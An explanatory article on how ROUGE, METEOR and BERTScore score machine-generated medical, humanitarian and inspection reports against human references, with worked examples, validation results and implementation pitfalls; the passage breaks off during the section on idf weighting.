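# ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore as Measures of Quality in Generated Domain Reports

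## Generated reports and the practice of scoring them against a human text

ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore are automatic scores for machine-written text. Each compares the text with one that a person wrote for the same task and gives a higher score the more alike they are. ROUGE and METEOR count shared words and phrases, while BERTScore compares the numerical representations that a language model gives the words. Together with BLEU, an older score from machine translation, they make up the overlap metrics. Researchers designed them for translations, image captions and short summaries, and later applied them to reports in medicine, disaster relief and other specialist fields, where readers act on the facts a report contains.

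### What a domain report contains

A generated domain report is a specialist document that a computer system drafts from evidence such as an X-ray image, a recorded conversation or a day's field messages. *A Survey of Evaluation Methods of Generated Medical Textual Reports* (Zhou, Ringeval and Portet, 2023) describes the medical systems as intended to save experts' writing time and support decisions.

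A radiology report has a fairly fixed layout. *Learning to Summarize Radiology Findings* (2018) describes a Background section on the patient and the exam, a Findings section with detailed observations, and a short Impression that summarizes them. Earlier surveys it cites found that more than half of referring physicians read only the Impression. Most current systems for chest X-rays nevertheless write the Findings. *Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 29 models on a public leaderboard for Findings alone and nine on the leaderboard for Findings and Impression together.

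A consultation note records what the patient described, what the clinician observed, the diagnosis and the plan. "AI scribes" now draft these notes by listening to the visit. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31 physicians at one Californian health system produced 7,545 notes this way in two months of 2024. Among the 960 notes with editing data, the physicians left about one in seven unedited, so any errors in those drafts went into the medical record.

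Humanitarian organisations write situation reports during floods, earthquakes and wars. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) describes the situation report as a dated, attributed document that helps coordinate the response by giving current needs, actions, gaps and key figures. Governments, aid agencies and international bodies read these reports, which staff usually compile by hand from many sources. The system in *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri, 2025) compiles them automatically, with citations, using between 47 and 143 documents per event. Inspection reports do a similar job on a smaller scale. The owner of a bridge or boiler uses the inspector's findings to decide what to repair.

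Readers need different things from these documents than from a news summary, which can usually omit a secondary detail with little harm. Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022) write in *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* that in medical text, the usual criteria of fluency and relevance are replaced by others, such as contradictions, misleading information and the omission of important negatives. An important negative is something the clinician checked for and did not find, such as blood in the stool.

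The decision based on a report often depends on a single phrase. The errors that physicians in the Californian pilot rated most severe included a note that wrongly told a patient to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. The surrounding text tends to be routine. Radiologists rely on template sentences, especially for normal findings, and *Show, Describe and Conclude* (2020) lists typical ones from a public set of chest X-ray reports, such as "the heart size is normal" and "no acute bony abnormality". *Replace and Report* (2023) points out that even a report on an abnormal image has more sentences about normal findings than abnormal ones, because one report covers several organs.

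### Candidate, reference and three kinds of error

The machine-written report under evaluation is the candidate. The human-written report beside which a metric sets it is the reference. An invented finding from the inspection of a steel structure shows how the two can differ:

- Reference: "the inspection found a 3 cm crack in the north support beam and no corrosion"
- Candidate A, wrong: "the inspection found a 9 cm crack in the south support beam and no corrosion"
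- Candidate B, correct: "a crack 30 mm long was seen on the northern girder which shows no rust"
- Candidate C, incomplete: "the inspection found no corrosion in the north support beam"

A metric works on tokens (words or pieces of words) and n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens), not on findings. If every word counts as one token, the reference has 15 tokens and 14 bigrams (two-token runs), starting with "the inspection" and "inspection found".

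Candidate A contains two inaccuracies, since it triples the crack's length and places it on the wrong beam. Candidate C is accurate but contains an omission that leaves an owner with no reason to send anyone to the north beam. A candidate that added a loose bolt nobody had seen would contain a fabrication. Candidate B has none of these errors. It gives the length in millimetres and replaces "support beam" with "girder" and "corrosion" with "rust", which means the same on a steel beam.

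Researchers classify errors in slightly different ways. Moramarco and colleagues used two categories, incorrect statements and omissions, and marked an error as critical if it would lead to medico-legal liability. *Beyond human ears*, a commentary on AI scribes, separates fabrications, omissions and misinterpretations. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* groups fabrications and inaccuracies together as "commission" errors. In that study, the scribe got 46 of 2,160 recorded items wrong, 36 by commission and 10 by omission. One entry recorded a dose of 145 mg as 160 mg. Another recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies, which shows that the categories can overlap, because the entry states something false and also omits a fact.

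All three types of error occur in routine use. Taylor and colleagues had physicians check 356 of the pilot's drafts. The physicians found omissions in 18%, hallucinations (fabricated content) in 11.5%, and "accidental inclusions" in 9.3%, meaning real material from the visit that the scribe recorded incorrectly or attributed to the wrong person. One draft listed the spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. The rates are rough because the physicians were volunteers judging notes of their own visits.

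Most of these errors were minor, and only 19 of the 356 notes contained one that the physicians thought could do serious harm. An error's type is therefore a poor guide to its severity. A difference from the reference is a harmful error if it could change what the reader decides. Differences in wording, order or trivial detail that would not affect the decision are harmless rewrites. Jeong and colleagues applied a similar test when they asked radiologists to compare pairs of reports. They counted two reports as equivalent if a treating physician would identify the same findings in either and reach the same clinical decisions. By that standard, "No acute cardiothoracic abnormality" can replace a list of normal findings even though the two share almost no words.

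### Why a human text became the yardstick

The obvious way to judge a report is to have an expert read it, but this is slow. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues complained in *BLEU* that human evaluation of translations could take weeks or months, while developers needed to know the effect of changes they made daily. Their automatic alternative assumed that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. Summarisation had the same problem, and Lin wrote in *ROUGE* that even a simple manual evaluation at the Document Understanding Conference, a US series of summarisation contests, would take over 3,000 hours. The contests had already paid people to write model summaries, so a program could compare each new system's output with those at almost no further cost.

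Expert review is even more expensive for specialist reports, because few people are qualified to do it and privacy rules out most crowdsourcing. Moramarco and colleagues needed about 30 working hours from each of five clinicians, spread over eight weeks, to assess 285 consultation notes, or roughly half an hour of clinician time per note. Jeong and colleagues call manual review by radiologists "not scalable". They recruited 13 radiologists to check 480 pairs of reports, but running nine models on their largest test set, of 10,000 imaging studies, produces up to 90,000 candidate reports. Radiologists had already written a report for each study in that set as part of their routine work, so the references came at no extra cost.

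Automatic scoring became common because it is cheaper than human evaluation. *References Matter* (2025) found that 79% of the summarisation papers it surveyed used ROUGE and 44% used BERTScore. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of text-based medical report generation. Nine included any human evaluation, and only three tested whether the reports helped anyone do a task.

Scoring a generated text against a human one is less well justified for reports than for translations. A translator has to convey the content of the source, so two good translations largely share their content, but the writer of a report also chooses what to include. Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports*, recall that the summarisation contests ran into this problem early, because different people's summaries of the same material differed markedly. The human text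 can also be wrong. The clinicians in the consultation study, who did not know that a doctor had written one note in every five, found an average of 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions in the doctors' notes, compared with 3.9 and 6.6 in the machine's. On review, some of the doctors' "errors" turned out to be reasonable inferences, and some of the omissions were a matter of personal style.

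### Three questions about one report

Asking whether a report is good combines several questions that can have different answers. Kumar separates three: whether the report covers the right topics, whether its claims match the facts or at least an authoritative record of them, and whether the evidence supplied to the system could have supported those claims.

In Kumar's own experiment, language models wrote situation reports on past disasters from a sample of each day's English-language tweets. For Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019, another language model checked the reports for 15 types of information that professional reports contain. The best group of machine reports scored 0.827 and the professional ones 0.821. Chance could easily explain the difference, and three other judge models scored the professional reports higher. The machine reports therefore came close to the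 professional ones on topics but not on facts. Across Idai and two hurricanes, they reproduced only 5 to 11% of the figures in official reports from the same day.

The answer to the third question explains much of that gap. Between 85 and 90% of the figures in the machine reports appeared in the day's tweets, so the systems had mostly not made them up. But most of the official figures were missing from the tweets, so no system could have recovered them from that input. Automatic number matching found 14 to 20% of the official figures there, and even that was too high, because only four of the 25 matches Kumar checked by hand were genuine. Kumar also warns that a machine figure missing from the official report is unverified but may still be true.

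The inspection example shows the same division. Candidate A covers every topic in the reference but gets two facts wrong, while candidate C is accurate but omits the most important topic. If the system had seen only photographs without a scale, a candidate that correctly gave "3 cm" would be right by luck, and a reader could not tell this from its wording or the reference. Mayfield and colleagues count such true but unsupported statements as hallucinations, along with false ones, and ask for citations so that readers can check each claim against its source.

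### How researchers test a metric

A metric is useful only if its scores track something that people care about, and researchers check this in two main ways. The older way is to collect expert ratings of a set of reports and compute their correlation with the metric's scores. Pearson's coefficient measures how nearly the two sets of numbers lie on a straight line. For metric scores $x_i$ and expert ratings $y_i$ with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, it is

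$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

and it runs from −1 (perfect opposition) through 0 to 1 (perfect agreement). Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to the ranks, so only the order counts. Kendall's coefficient also uses order alone: it compares the number of pairs that metric and experts put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders.

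The result depends heavily on what goes into the formula. Report-level correlation uses the score and rating of each individual report. System-level correlation first averages both over all the reports that one system wrote, and then compares the averages. The two can even have opposite signs, as in this invented case:

| System | Report | Expert rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 4 | 0.3 |
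| X | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Y | 3 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Y | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |

System Y has both the higher average expert rating (4 against 3) and the higher average metric score (0.5 against 0.4), so the metric ranks the two systems in the same order as the experts. Across the four individual reports, however, the correlation between expert ratings and metric scores is −0.6, and within each system the report that the experts rated lower has the higher metric score.

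Papineni and colleagues say in a footnote that BLEU need only match human judgement when averaged over a whole test set, because quirks of phrasing should cancel out when all systems face the same references. Lin likewise validated ROUGE on system averages. That may be enough for a developer choosing between two systems, but a physician reading a single draft needs the metric to agree with human judgement on individual reports. System-level correlations also tend to rest on few data points. Lin had between 6 and 18 systems per task, and Kumar, with four, treats the resulting correlations as descriptive only. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) compared twelve ways of grouping the data and computing the coefficient, and found that the choice affects how well a test can tell metrics apart. A statement that a metric "correlates with human judgement"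 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the grouping and the coefficient.

Such a figure is easier to interpret alongside the level of agreement among experts and the result of a trivial baseline. In the consultation study, expert agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect was 0.54 for the number of incorrect statements and 0.37 for omissions, both below the 0.667 that the scale's author treats as the lowest acceptable value. The length of a note alone had a Spearman correlation of 0.41 with the time clinicians took to correct it, so a metric that does no better than 0.41 is no more informative about correction time than a count of sentences.

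The newer way of testing needs far fewer ratings. Researchers make a known change to a text and measure how the score responds, so they already know which version is better. *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025) describes the technique as widely used. The score should fall if the change introduces an error and stay about the same if it only rewords the text. *CTest-Metric* (2026) applies both tests to metrics for CT scan reports, using errors of increasing severity, and adds a comparison with experts. *Sci2Pol* (2025) runs similar tests on policy briefs, deleting whole sections in one and rephrasing sentences in another.

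Planted changes may not resemble the errors that real systems make, and some kinds of change favour or handicap a particular metric by design. Rewrites also need checking, because a careless paraphrase can alter a finding. Jeong and colleagues had a language model rewrite radiologists' reports and then check each rewrite in a separate step. Radiologists reviewed a sample and judged that 98.8% of those rewrites would not change any clinical decision.

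Candidates A, B and C are small examples of such planted changes. A metric that reflected the needs of the structure's owner would rank B above both A and C.

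## ROUGE and METEOR: counting shared words

ROUGE and METEOR both rank A first, with its two wrong facts, then C, which leaves out the crack, and B last. For texts this short, the word counts behind both scores are easy to check by hand.

### ROUGE-N: shared runs of words

ROUGE is a family of scores. ROUGE-N counts the n-grams of length N that the two texts have in common, so ROUGE-1 compares single words and ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighbouring words. A repeated n-gram counts only as often as it occurs in both texts. If the reference contains "the" twice and the candidate contains it five times, that makes two matches. With $M$ matches in total,

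$$R = \frac{M}{\text{n-grams in the reference}}, \qquad P = \frac{M}{\text{n-grams in the candidate}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall ($R$) is the share of the reference that appears in the candidate. Precision ($P$) is the share of the candidate that appears in the reference. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high.

Lin originally defined ROUGE-N as recall alone, whereas the related metric BLEU relies on precision. Recall was a reasonable choice for the summarisation contests, where every system wrote to the same length. Without a length limit, a candidate can raise its recall by being longer, and one that contained the whole reference plus ten invented findings would have a recall of 1. Grusky (2023) notes in *Rogue Scores*, a review of how researchers use the metric, that F1 on the full text has since become standard, although many authors still call ROUGE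 "recall-oriented".

### ROUGE-L: shared words in the same order

ROUGE-L drops the requirement that matching words be next to each other. It uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has $L$ words, the reference $m$ and the candidate $n$, then

$$R = \frac{L}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{L}{n}, \qquad F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{R+\beta^2 P}$$

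Setting β to 1 gives F1, and a larger β gives recall more weight. The contests used a β so large that only recall counted.

Lin explained the point of ROUGE-L with variations on one sentence, "police killed the gunman". With that sentence as the reference, the F1 scores are:

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "police kill the gunman" | 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.75 |
| "the gunman kill police" | 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.50 |
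| "the gunman police killed" | 1.00 | 0.667 | 0.50 |

Suppose the reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" describe opposite events, but they get the same ROUGE-2 score because each shares only the bigram "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L scores the first candidate higher because three of its words match the reference in order, compared with two for the second.

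The ROUGE-2 scores tie only because "kill" and "killed" count as different words. Many ROUGE programs offer stemming, which reduces words to their stems before matching. With stemming, "police kill the gunman" scores 1 on all three measures. "The gunman kill police" still scores 0.333 on ROUGE-2 and 0.5 on ROUGE-L, but its ROUGE-1 score rises to 1, even though it reverses who killed whom.

ROUGE-L also misses some matches because it counts only one subsequence. "The gunman police killed" contains both "the gunman" and "police killed", but in the reverse of the reference's order, so only one phrase counts and the sentence scores 0.5, the same as the one in which the gunman does the killing. Lin also proposed ROUGE-W, which gives extra credit when the words of the subsequence are adjacent, and ROUGE-S, which counts pairs of words that occur in the same order at any distance. ROUGE-S gives the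 three candidates 0.5, 0.167 and 0.333, a ranking that fits their meaning better, but Grusky found both variants rare in published work.

ROUGE-L has two versions, which can give very different scores for texts of several sentences. The sentence-level version treats the whole text as one string of words. The summary-level version compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence and counts all the words that match in any of these comparisons. If a reference reads "the bolts are tight. no cracks were seen." and a candidate has the same two sentences in the opposite order, the summary-level score is 1, but the sentence-level score is 0.5 because a single ordered series of matching words can include only one of the two sentences.

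### ROUGE on the inspection reports

Against the reference's 15 words and 14 bigrams, with F1 and no stemming, the three candidates score as follows:

| Candidate | Words | Shared words | Shared bigrams | Longest common subsequence | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 15 | 13 | 10 | 13 | 0.867 | 0.714 | 0.867 |
| B (correct) | 15 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.267 | 0 | 0.267 |
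| C (incomplete) | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 0.800 | 0.609 | 0.640 |

Candidate A differs from the reference in two words, "9" for "3" and "south" for "north". Each substitution breaks two bigrams, so 10 of 14 still match. Candidate B shares only "a", "crack", "the" and "no" with the reference, and no two of these words are adjacent in both texts, so none of its bigrams match.

Every word of candidate C occurs in the reference, so its ROUGE-1 precision is 1. Its recall is 10/15, and its F1 is 0.8. Two of its nine bigrams, "found no" and "corrosion in", are not in the reference, because the candidate moves "no corrosion" forward to replace the mention of the crack. This also removes "no corrosion" from the common subsequence, which is "the inspection found in the north support beam".

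Stemming would change none of these scores, since the stemmer does not reduce "northern" to "north".

### How Lin validated ROUGE

Lin tested ROUGE on news summaries from the 2001, 2002 and 2003 contests. Human assessors had already gone through a person's summary unit by unit, judging how much of each unit the system's summary covered. Lin then computed the system-level Pearson correlation between ROUGE and these coverage scores. For summaries of about 100 words, with one reference and no stemming, the results were:

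| Source of each summary | Year | Systems | Summaries judged per system | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article | 2001 | 12 | 149 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| One article | 2002 | 14 | 295 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Several articles | 2001 | 14 | 29 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Several articles | 2002 | 10 | 59 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Several articles | 2003 | 18 | 30 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

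The near-perfect correlations all come from summaries of single articles in one year. For summaries of several articles, ROUGE-L's correlation never exceeded 0.62 when it used one reference. Extra references helped a little, and with four in 2003, ROUGE-2 rose to 0.79 and ROUGE-L to 0.53. Removing stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of") sometimes helped far more, raising ROUGE-1 on the 2001 multi-article task from 0.48 to 0.86. Such a large change suggests that much of the word overlap in those summaries had little to do with their content.

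Lin suspected that the assessors had judged too few multi-document summaries to give stable averages. The 2002 figures, which are based on about twice as many, are consistent with that explanation. Lin still described achieving a high correlation with human judgments on multi-document summaries as an open research topic. The multi-document results are more relevant to a humanitarian situation report, which compiles dozens of documents.

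The human scores in this test also measured only how much of the human summary each system's summary covered, not its overall quality. Assessors averaged coverage over the units of the human summary, so adding an invented sentence to a system's summary could not lower its score. A correlation of 0.99 with these scores therefore shows that ROUGE can rank summarisers by coverage, but it is not evidence that ROUGE detects fabrications.

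### How METEOR works

Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, designed their metric for machine translation, to remedy what they saw as BLEU's weaknesses. They wanted a score that took recall into account and was useful for single sentences. METEOR first builds an alignment, in which each word of the candidate pairs with at most one word of the reference. By default it does so in three stages:

1. The exact stage pairs identical words.
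2. The stem stage takes the words left over and pairs those with the same stem, such as "computers" and "computer".
3. The synonym stage pairs remaining words that share an entry in WordNet, a general dictionary of English that groups words by meaning.

Within each stage, METEOR keeps the largest possible set of word pairs. If several sets tie for largest, it takes the one with the fewest crossings. A crossing is a point where two lines connecting paired words would intersect if one text were written above the other.

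The number of paired words gives precision and recall as in ROUGE-1, but METEOR combines them with most of the weight on recall:

$$F_{mean} = \frac{10PR}{R+9P}$$

It then applies a penalty for scattered matches. A chunk is a run of paired words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts, and

$$\text{Penalty} = 0.5\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matches}}\right)^3, \qquad \text{METEOR} = F_{mean}\,(1-\text{Penalty})$$

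In Banerjee and Lavie's example, the candidate is "the president spoke to the audience" and the reference is "the president then spoke to the audience". All six candidate words match, so precision is 1 and recall is 6/7, which gives an $F_{mean}$ of 0.870. The missing "then" splits the match into two chunks, "the president" and "spoke to the audience". The penalty is therefore $0.5 \times (2/6)^3$, about 0.019, which lowers the score from 0.870 to 0.853.

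The penalty reaches its maximum of 0.5 when no two matched words are neighbours in both texts. This can happen even when the texts share whole phrases, if a repeated word is matched to the wrong occurrence. In *Sample usage for meteor*, part of the documentation for NLTK, a widely used Python library for language processing, "on the mat sat the cat" scores 0.5 against "The cat sat on the mat". The obvious alignment keeps "on the mat" and "the cat" whole, which gives three chunks and would give a score of 0.938. But swapping the matches for the two occurrences of "the" produces fewer crossings, so METEOR uses that alignment and every word becomes its own chunk.

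With exact matching only, the inspection reports score:

| Candidate | Matches | Precision | Recall | $F_{mean}$ | Chunks | Penalty | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 13 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 3 | 0.006 | 0.861 |
| B (correct) | 4 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.133 |
| C (incomplete) | 10 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.690 | 3 | 0.014 | 0.680 |

Because METEOR emphasizes recall, C has an $F_{mean}$ of 0.690, whereas its F1 would be 0.8. The wrong length and the wrong beam in A split its 13 matches into three chunks, which produces a penalty of less than 1%. B's four matches are scattered, so the penalty halves its already low score.

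### Synonyms in specialist text

METEOR's synonym stage can only partly correct the low score of candidate B, which says "girder" and "rust" where the reference says "beam" and "corrosion". If a dictionary matched both pairs, and also matched "northern" with "north", B would have seven matches in five chunks and score 0.382. That is nearly three times its score with exact matching, but still far below 0.680 for the report that omits the crack.

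METEOR's synonym matching may help less with domain reports because it relies on WordNet, a general resource with no special focus on radiology or engineering. It also matches two words if they have any meaning in common, whether or not the texts use them in that meaning. Banerjee and Lavie themselves call this "a poor-man's synonymy detection algorithm".

METEOR's synonym matching also works word by word, but specialist synonyms are often phrases. Krishna's *Source code for nltk.translate.meteor_score*, the NLTK version of the metric, discards every WordNet synonym of more than one word. "Heart attack" can therefore match "myocardial infarction" only if WordNet lists the individual words as synonyms.

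Later versions of METEOR added a fourth stage that matches whole phrases. Denkowski and Lavie (2014), in *Meteor Universal*, extract the phrase pairs automatically from the bilingual texts that developers use to train translation systems. The coverage of vocabulary from a bridge inspection or a chest X-ray therefore depends on the subjects of those texts.

Some researchers have also added synonyms to ROUGE. Ganesan (2018), in *ROUGE 2.0*, scored a short phone review that used "screen" where the reference had "display". Treating the two as the same word raised ROUGE-1 from 0.571 to 0.667. The program uses WordNet by default, but users can substitute a dictionary for their own field, which someone has to compile first.

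### How METEOR was validated and retuned

Banerjee and Lavie tested METEOR on English machine translations of 664 Arabic and 920 Chinese sentences, each with four reference translations. Two people had rated every machine translation from one to five for adequacy (how much of the meaning it keeps) and for fluency. For the seven systems that translated from Chinese, METEOR's system-level scores had a correlation of 0.964 with these ratings, compared with 0.817 for BLEU. Plain word recall reached 0.941, so most of the gain over BLEU came from counting recall.

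METEOR's sentence-level correlation with human ratings was only 0.347 for Arabic and 0.331 for Chinese. Disagreement among the raters explains part of this, and adjusting for how strictly each person graded raised the figures to 0.403 and 0.365. The synonym stage contributed little. On the Arabic data, exact matching alone gave 0.312, stemming raised it to 0.329, and synonyms raised it to 0.347. The tests used short sentences with everyday vocabulary and four references each, which are easier conditions than a specialist report with a single reference.

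The constants in METEOR's formula came from early trials. Lavie and Agarwal (2007), in *Meteor*, replaced them with adjustable parameters:

$$F_{mean} = \frac{PR}{\alpha P + (1-\alpha)R}, \qquad \text{Penalty} = \gamma\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matches}}\right)^{\beta}$$

The original formula corresponds to α = 0.9, β = 3 and γ = 0.5. Lavie and Agarwal searched for the values that made scores correlate best with human ratings of translations, and arrived at 0.81, 0.83 and 0.28 for adequacy and fluency combined. On fresh test data, these values raised the correlation with the combined ratings only from 0.570 to 0.578. They change the candidates' scores much more. A falls from 0.861 to 0.795, C falls from 0.680 to 0.638 and B rises from 0.133 to 0.192, but the order stays the same.

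Denkowski's *Meteor 1.5* documentation lists another set of English defaults for four parameters, 0.85, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.75. This version also weights matches by type, giving 1 to an exact match, 0.8 to a synonym, and 0.6 to a stem or paraphrase.

### One name, different scores

A "METEOR" score in a paper may come from any of these versions. Hugging Face's evaluation library, which many researchers use, calls the NLTK program with the original parameter values of 0.9, 3 and 0.5. Researchers working on image captions often instead use a small Python wrapper, such as the one by Sivanath, which runs the Meteor 1.5 Java program with its English defaults.

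*Meh-Tricks* (cluebbers, 2024), a student project at the University of Göttingen, measured how much METEOR scores differ between software packages. It took about 13,000 news articles, used the first three sentences of each as its summary, and scored these summaries with eight packages. NLTK and Hugging Face both gave an average of 0.382, a wrapper around the Java original gave 0.218, and the lowest score was 0.167. Of the papers that named their METEOR software, roughly 60% used the Java program and 40% used NLTK or a derivative. A system could therefore appear to improve by 16 points on a 100-point scale just because its developers switched from the Java program to NLTK.

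ROUGE has the same problem on a larger scale. Grusky applied the original ROUGE program to the same kind of three-sentence summaries while changing one setting at a time. On a scale from 0 to 100, relative to F1 without stemming, the scores changed as follows:

| Change of setting | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stemming on | +1.68 | +0.54 | +1.31 |
| Stopwords removed | −2.21 | −0.58 | −0.99 |
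| Recall instead of F1 | +10.88 | +5.00 | +9.92 |
| β = 1.2 instead of 1 | +1.33 | +0.61 | +1.21 |
| Text not split into sentences | none | none | −11.17 |
| *For comparison: average gap between the top five systems* | *0.50* | *0.18* | *0.53* |

Every change in the table is larger than the gap between the leading systems on this task. The sizes of these changes come from one data set and one very simple summariser, and would differ on other texts. On the inspection reports, for instance, switching from F1 to recall lowers C's ROUGE-1 from 0.8 to 0.667 but leaves the scores of A and B unchanged, because A and B are the same length as the reference.

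A package developed at Microsoft sets β = 1.2 for ROUGE-L. Grusky traced this value to a mix-up with a ROUGE-W parameter that is also 1.2. Nearly every paper on image captioning now unintentionally reports this recall-weighted score.

Grusky also compared 17 alternative ROUGE packages with the original program on 13,000 summaries, and only one reproduced the original scores throughout. The errors ranged from random noise in the overall average to a wrong score for every text. For Google's package, 97% of the ROUGE-L scores differed from the original when stemming was off. This is because the package's "rougeL" option computes the sentence-level version, and users have to choose "rougeLsum" to get the summary-level one (*rouge-score 0.1.2*). With "rougeLsum", Grusky found differences only when stemming was on.

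Grusky showed how much such choices can raise a score by combining a faulty package with carefully selected settings, which increased the ROUGE-1 of the three-sentence summaries from 40.34 to 73.89. The best published system in the comparison scored 47.78.

The original ROUGE program's list of about 600 stopwords includes numbers and the names of days and months, according to the rouge-score documentation. Removing stopwords improved Lin's correlations on news, but in a domain report it can exclude important details, such as dates and quantities, from the comparison.

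Punctuation causes similar problems. By default, TorchMetrics' *ROUGE Score*, another implementation, replaces every character other than a letter or digit with a space, including decimal points and minus signs. "3.5 cm" and "5.3 cm" both become the tokens "3", "5" and "cm" in different orders, and ROUGE-1 ignores order, so it treats the two measurements as identical.

### What papers report about their settings

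A reader can allow for these differences only if authors describe what they did, and most have not. Grusky reviewed 2,834 papers with ROUGE scores published up to the end of 2022. Only 5% listed their settings and 35% named the software. Of those software citations, 76% were to packages with scoring errors. Under a lenient standard that a paper could meet just by releasing complete evaluation code, 20% of the evaluations were reproducible. For METEOR, cluebbers searched 1,613 papers that contained the word and found none that listed the metric's parameters, although the automatic search probably included a few papers about meteors rather than the metric.

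Reporting was not much better in papers from 2023. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, examined 110 papers from two leading conferences and counted 92 uses of ROUGE, 40 of BERTScore and 27 of METEOR. Of the papers that used ROUGE, 62.6% gave no details of the implementation. The two surveys used different venues and category definitions, so they cannot show a precise trend, but in both, most readers could not have told which program produced a score.

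Published results on how well these metrics perform are also hard to reproduce. *AllSummedUp* (2025), an open-source project, reran a range of summarisation metrics under uniform conditions and found that their performance differed, sometimes greatly, from what earlier papers had reported.

Authors rarely explain why they chose a metric. Schmidtová and colleagues found no stated reason for 76.9% of the metric uses they examined, and in another 10.3% the authors wrote that they were following previous work. Authors justified a metric by its correlation with human judgement in only five of more than 600 cases.

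## BERTScore: matching words by their contextual embeddings

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to give credit when different words express a similar meaning. They illustrate the need with the reference sentence "people like foreign cars". The sentence "consumers prefer imported cars" means nearly the same but shares only one word with it. "People like visiting places abroad" is about travel but shares two words with the reference, and BLEU and METEOR score it higher. ROUGE-1 also scores it higher, at 0.444 against 0.250.

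A second aim was to capture word order better. If a text changes "A because B" to "B because A", and A and B are long phrases, nearly all the n-grams stay the same and BLEU barely falls. Zhang and colleagues expected a language model's representation of the words to reflect such a change.

### From words to numbers

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a token, such as a word or word fragment. Older methods gave each word one fixed embedding. BERT, the language model BERTScore is named after, computes a new contextual embedding for every occurrence of a word, so "discharge" gets different numbers in "discharge from the wound" and "discharge from hospital". BERT first splits the text into tokens, breaking unfamiliar words into common fragments. Each of its layers then adjusts every token's numbers according to the tokens around it.

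BERT learned to do this from a very large collection of text, by predicting hidden words from the words around them. Words that fit the same gaps therefore tend to get similar embeddings, which should help BERTScore match pairs such as "girder" and "beam".

Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ point in the same direction:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}^{\top}\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

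The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and the denominator is the product of their vector lengths. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24/25, or 0.96. The maximum is 1, for lists that point in the same direction, and the minimum is −1, for lists that point in opposite directions. The same calculation applies to real embeddings, which have hundreds of entries or more.

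### Matching and averaging

BERTScore embeds the two texts separately and compares every token of one with every token of the other. If the reference has $m$ tokens, the candidate has $n$, and $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between reference token $i$ and candidate token $j$, recall and precision are

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\, s_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}\, s_{ij}$$

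For recall, the program finds the most similar candidate token for each reference token and averages these similarities. Precision is calculated in the same way, but by finding the most similar reference token for each candidate token. F1 combines the two as in ROUGE. Zhang and colleagues call the matching greedy because the program chooses the best counterpart for each token regardless of the other matches. Several tokens can therefore share one counterpart, which METEOR's one-to-one alignment does not allow.

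Suppose the reference is "a 3 cm crack" and the candidate is "a 9 cm crack". The similarities in this table are invented, but their range is realistic for the usual English model:

| Reference token | "a" | "9" | "cm" | "crack" | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| "3" | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| "cm" | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| "crack" | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

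Even identical words have a similarity slightly below 1 because their contexts differ. The highest values in the four rows average 0.98, which is the recall. Each column has the same maximum as the matching row, so precision and F1 are also 0.98. A candidate with the correct "3" would score 1, so tripling the length of the crack lowers the score by 0.02. ROUGE-1 falls to 0.75 because it treats "3" and "9" as different words.

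### Weighting rare words and rescaling

A user can give rare words more weight in the averages. The weight is the inverse document frequency (idf), which for $M$ reference texts is

$$\text{idf}(w) = -\log\left(\text{share of the } M \text{ references that contain } w\right)$$

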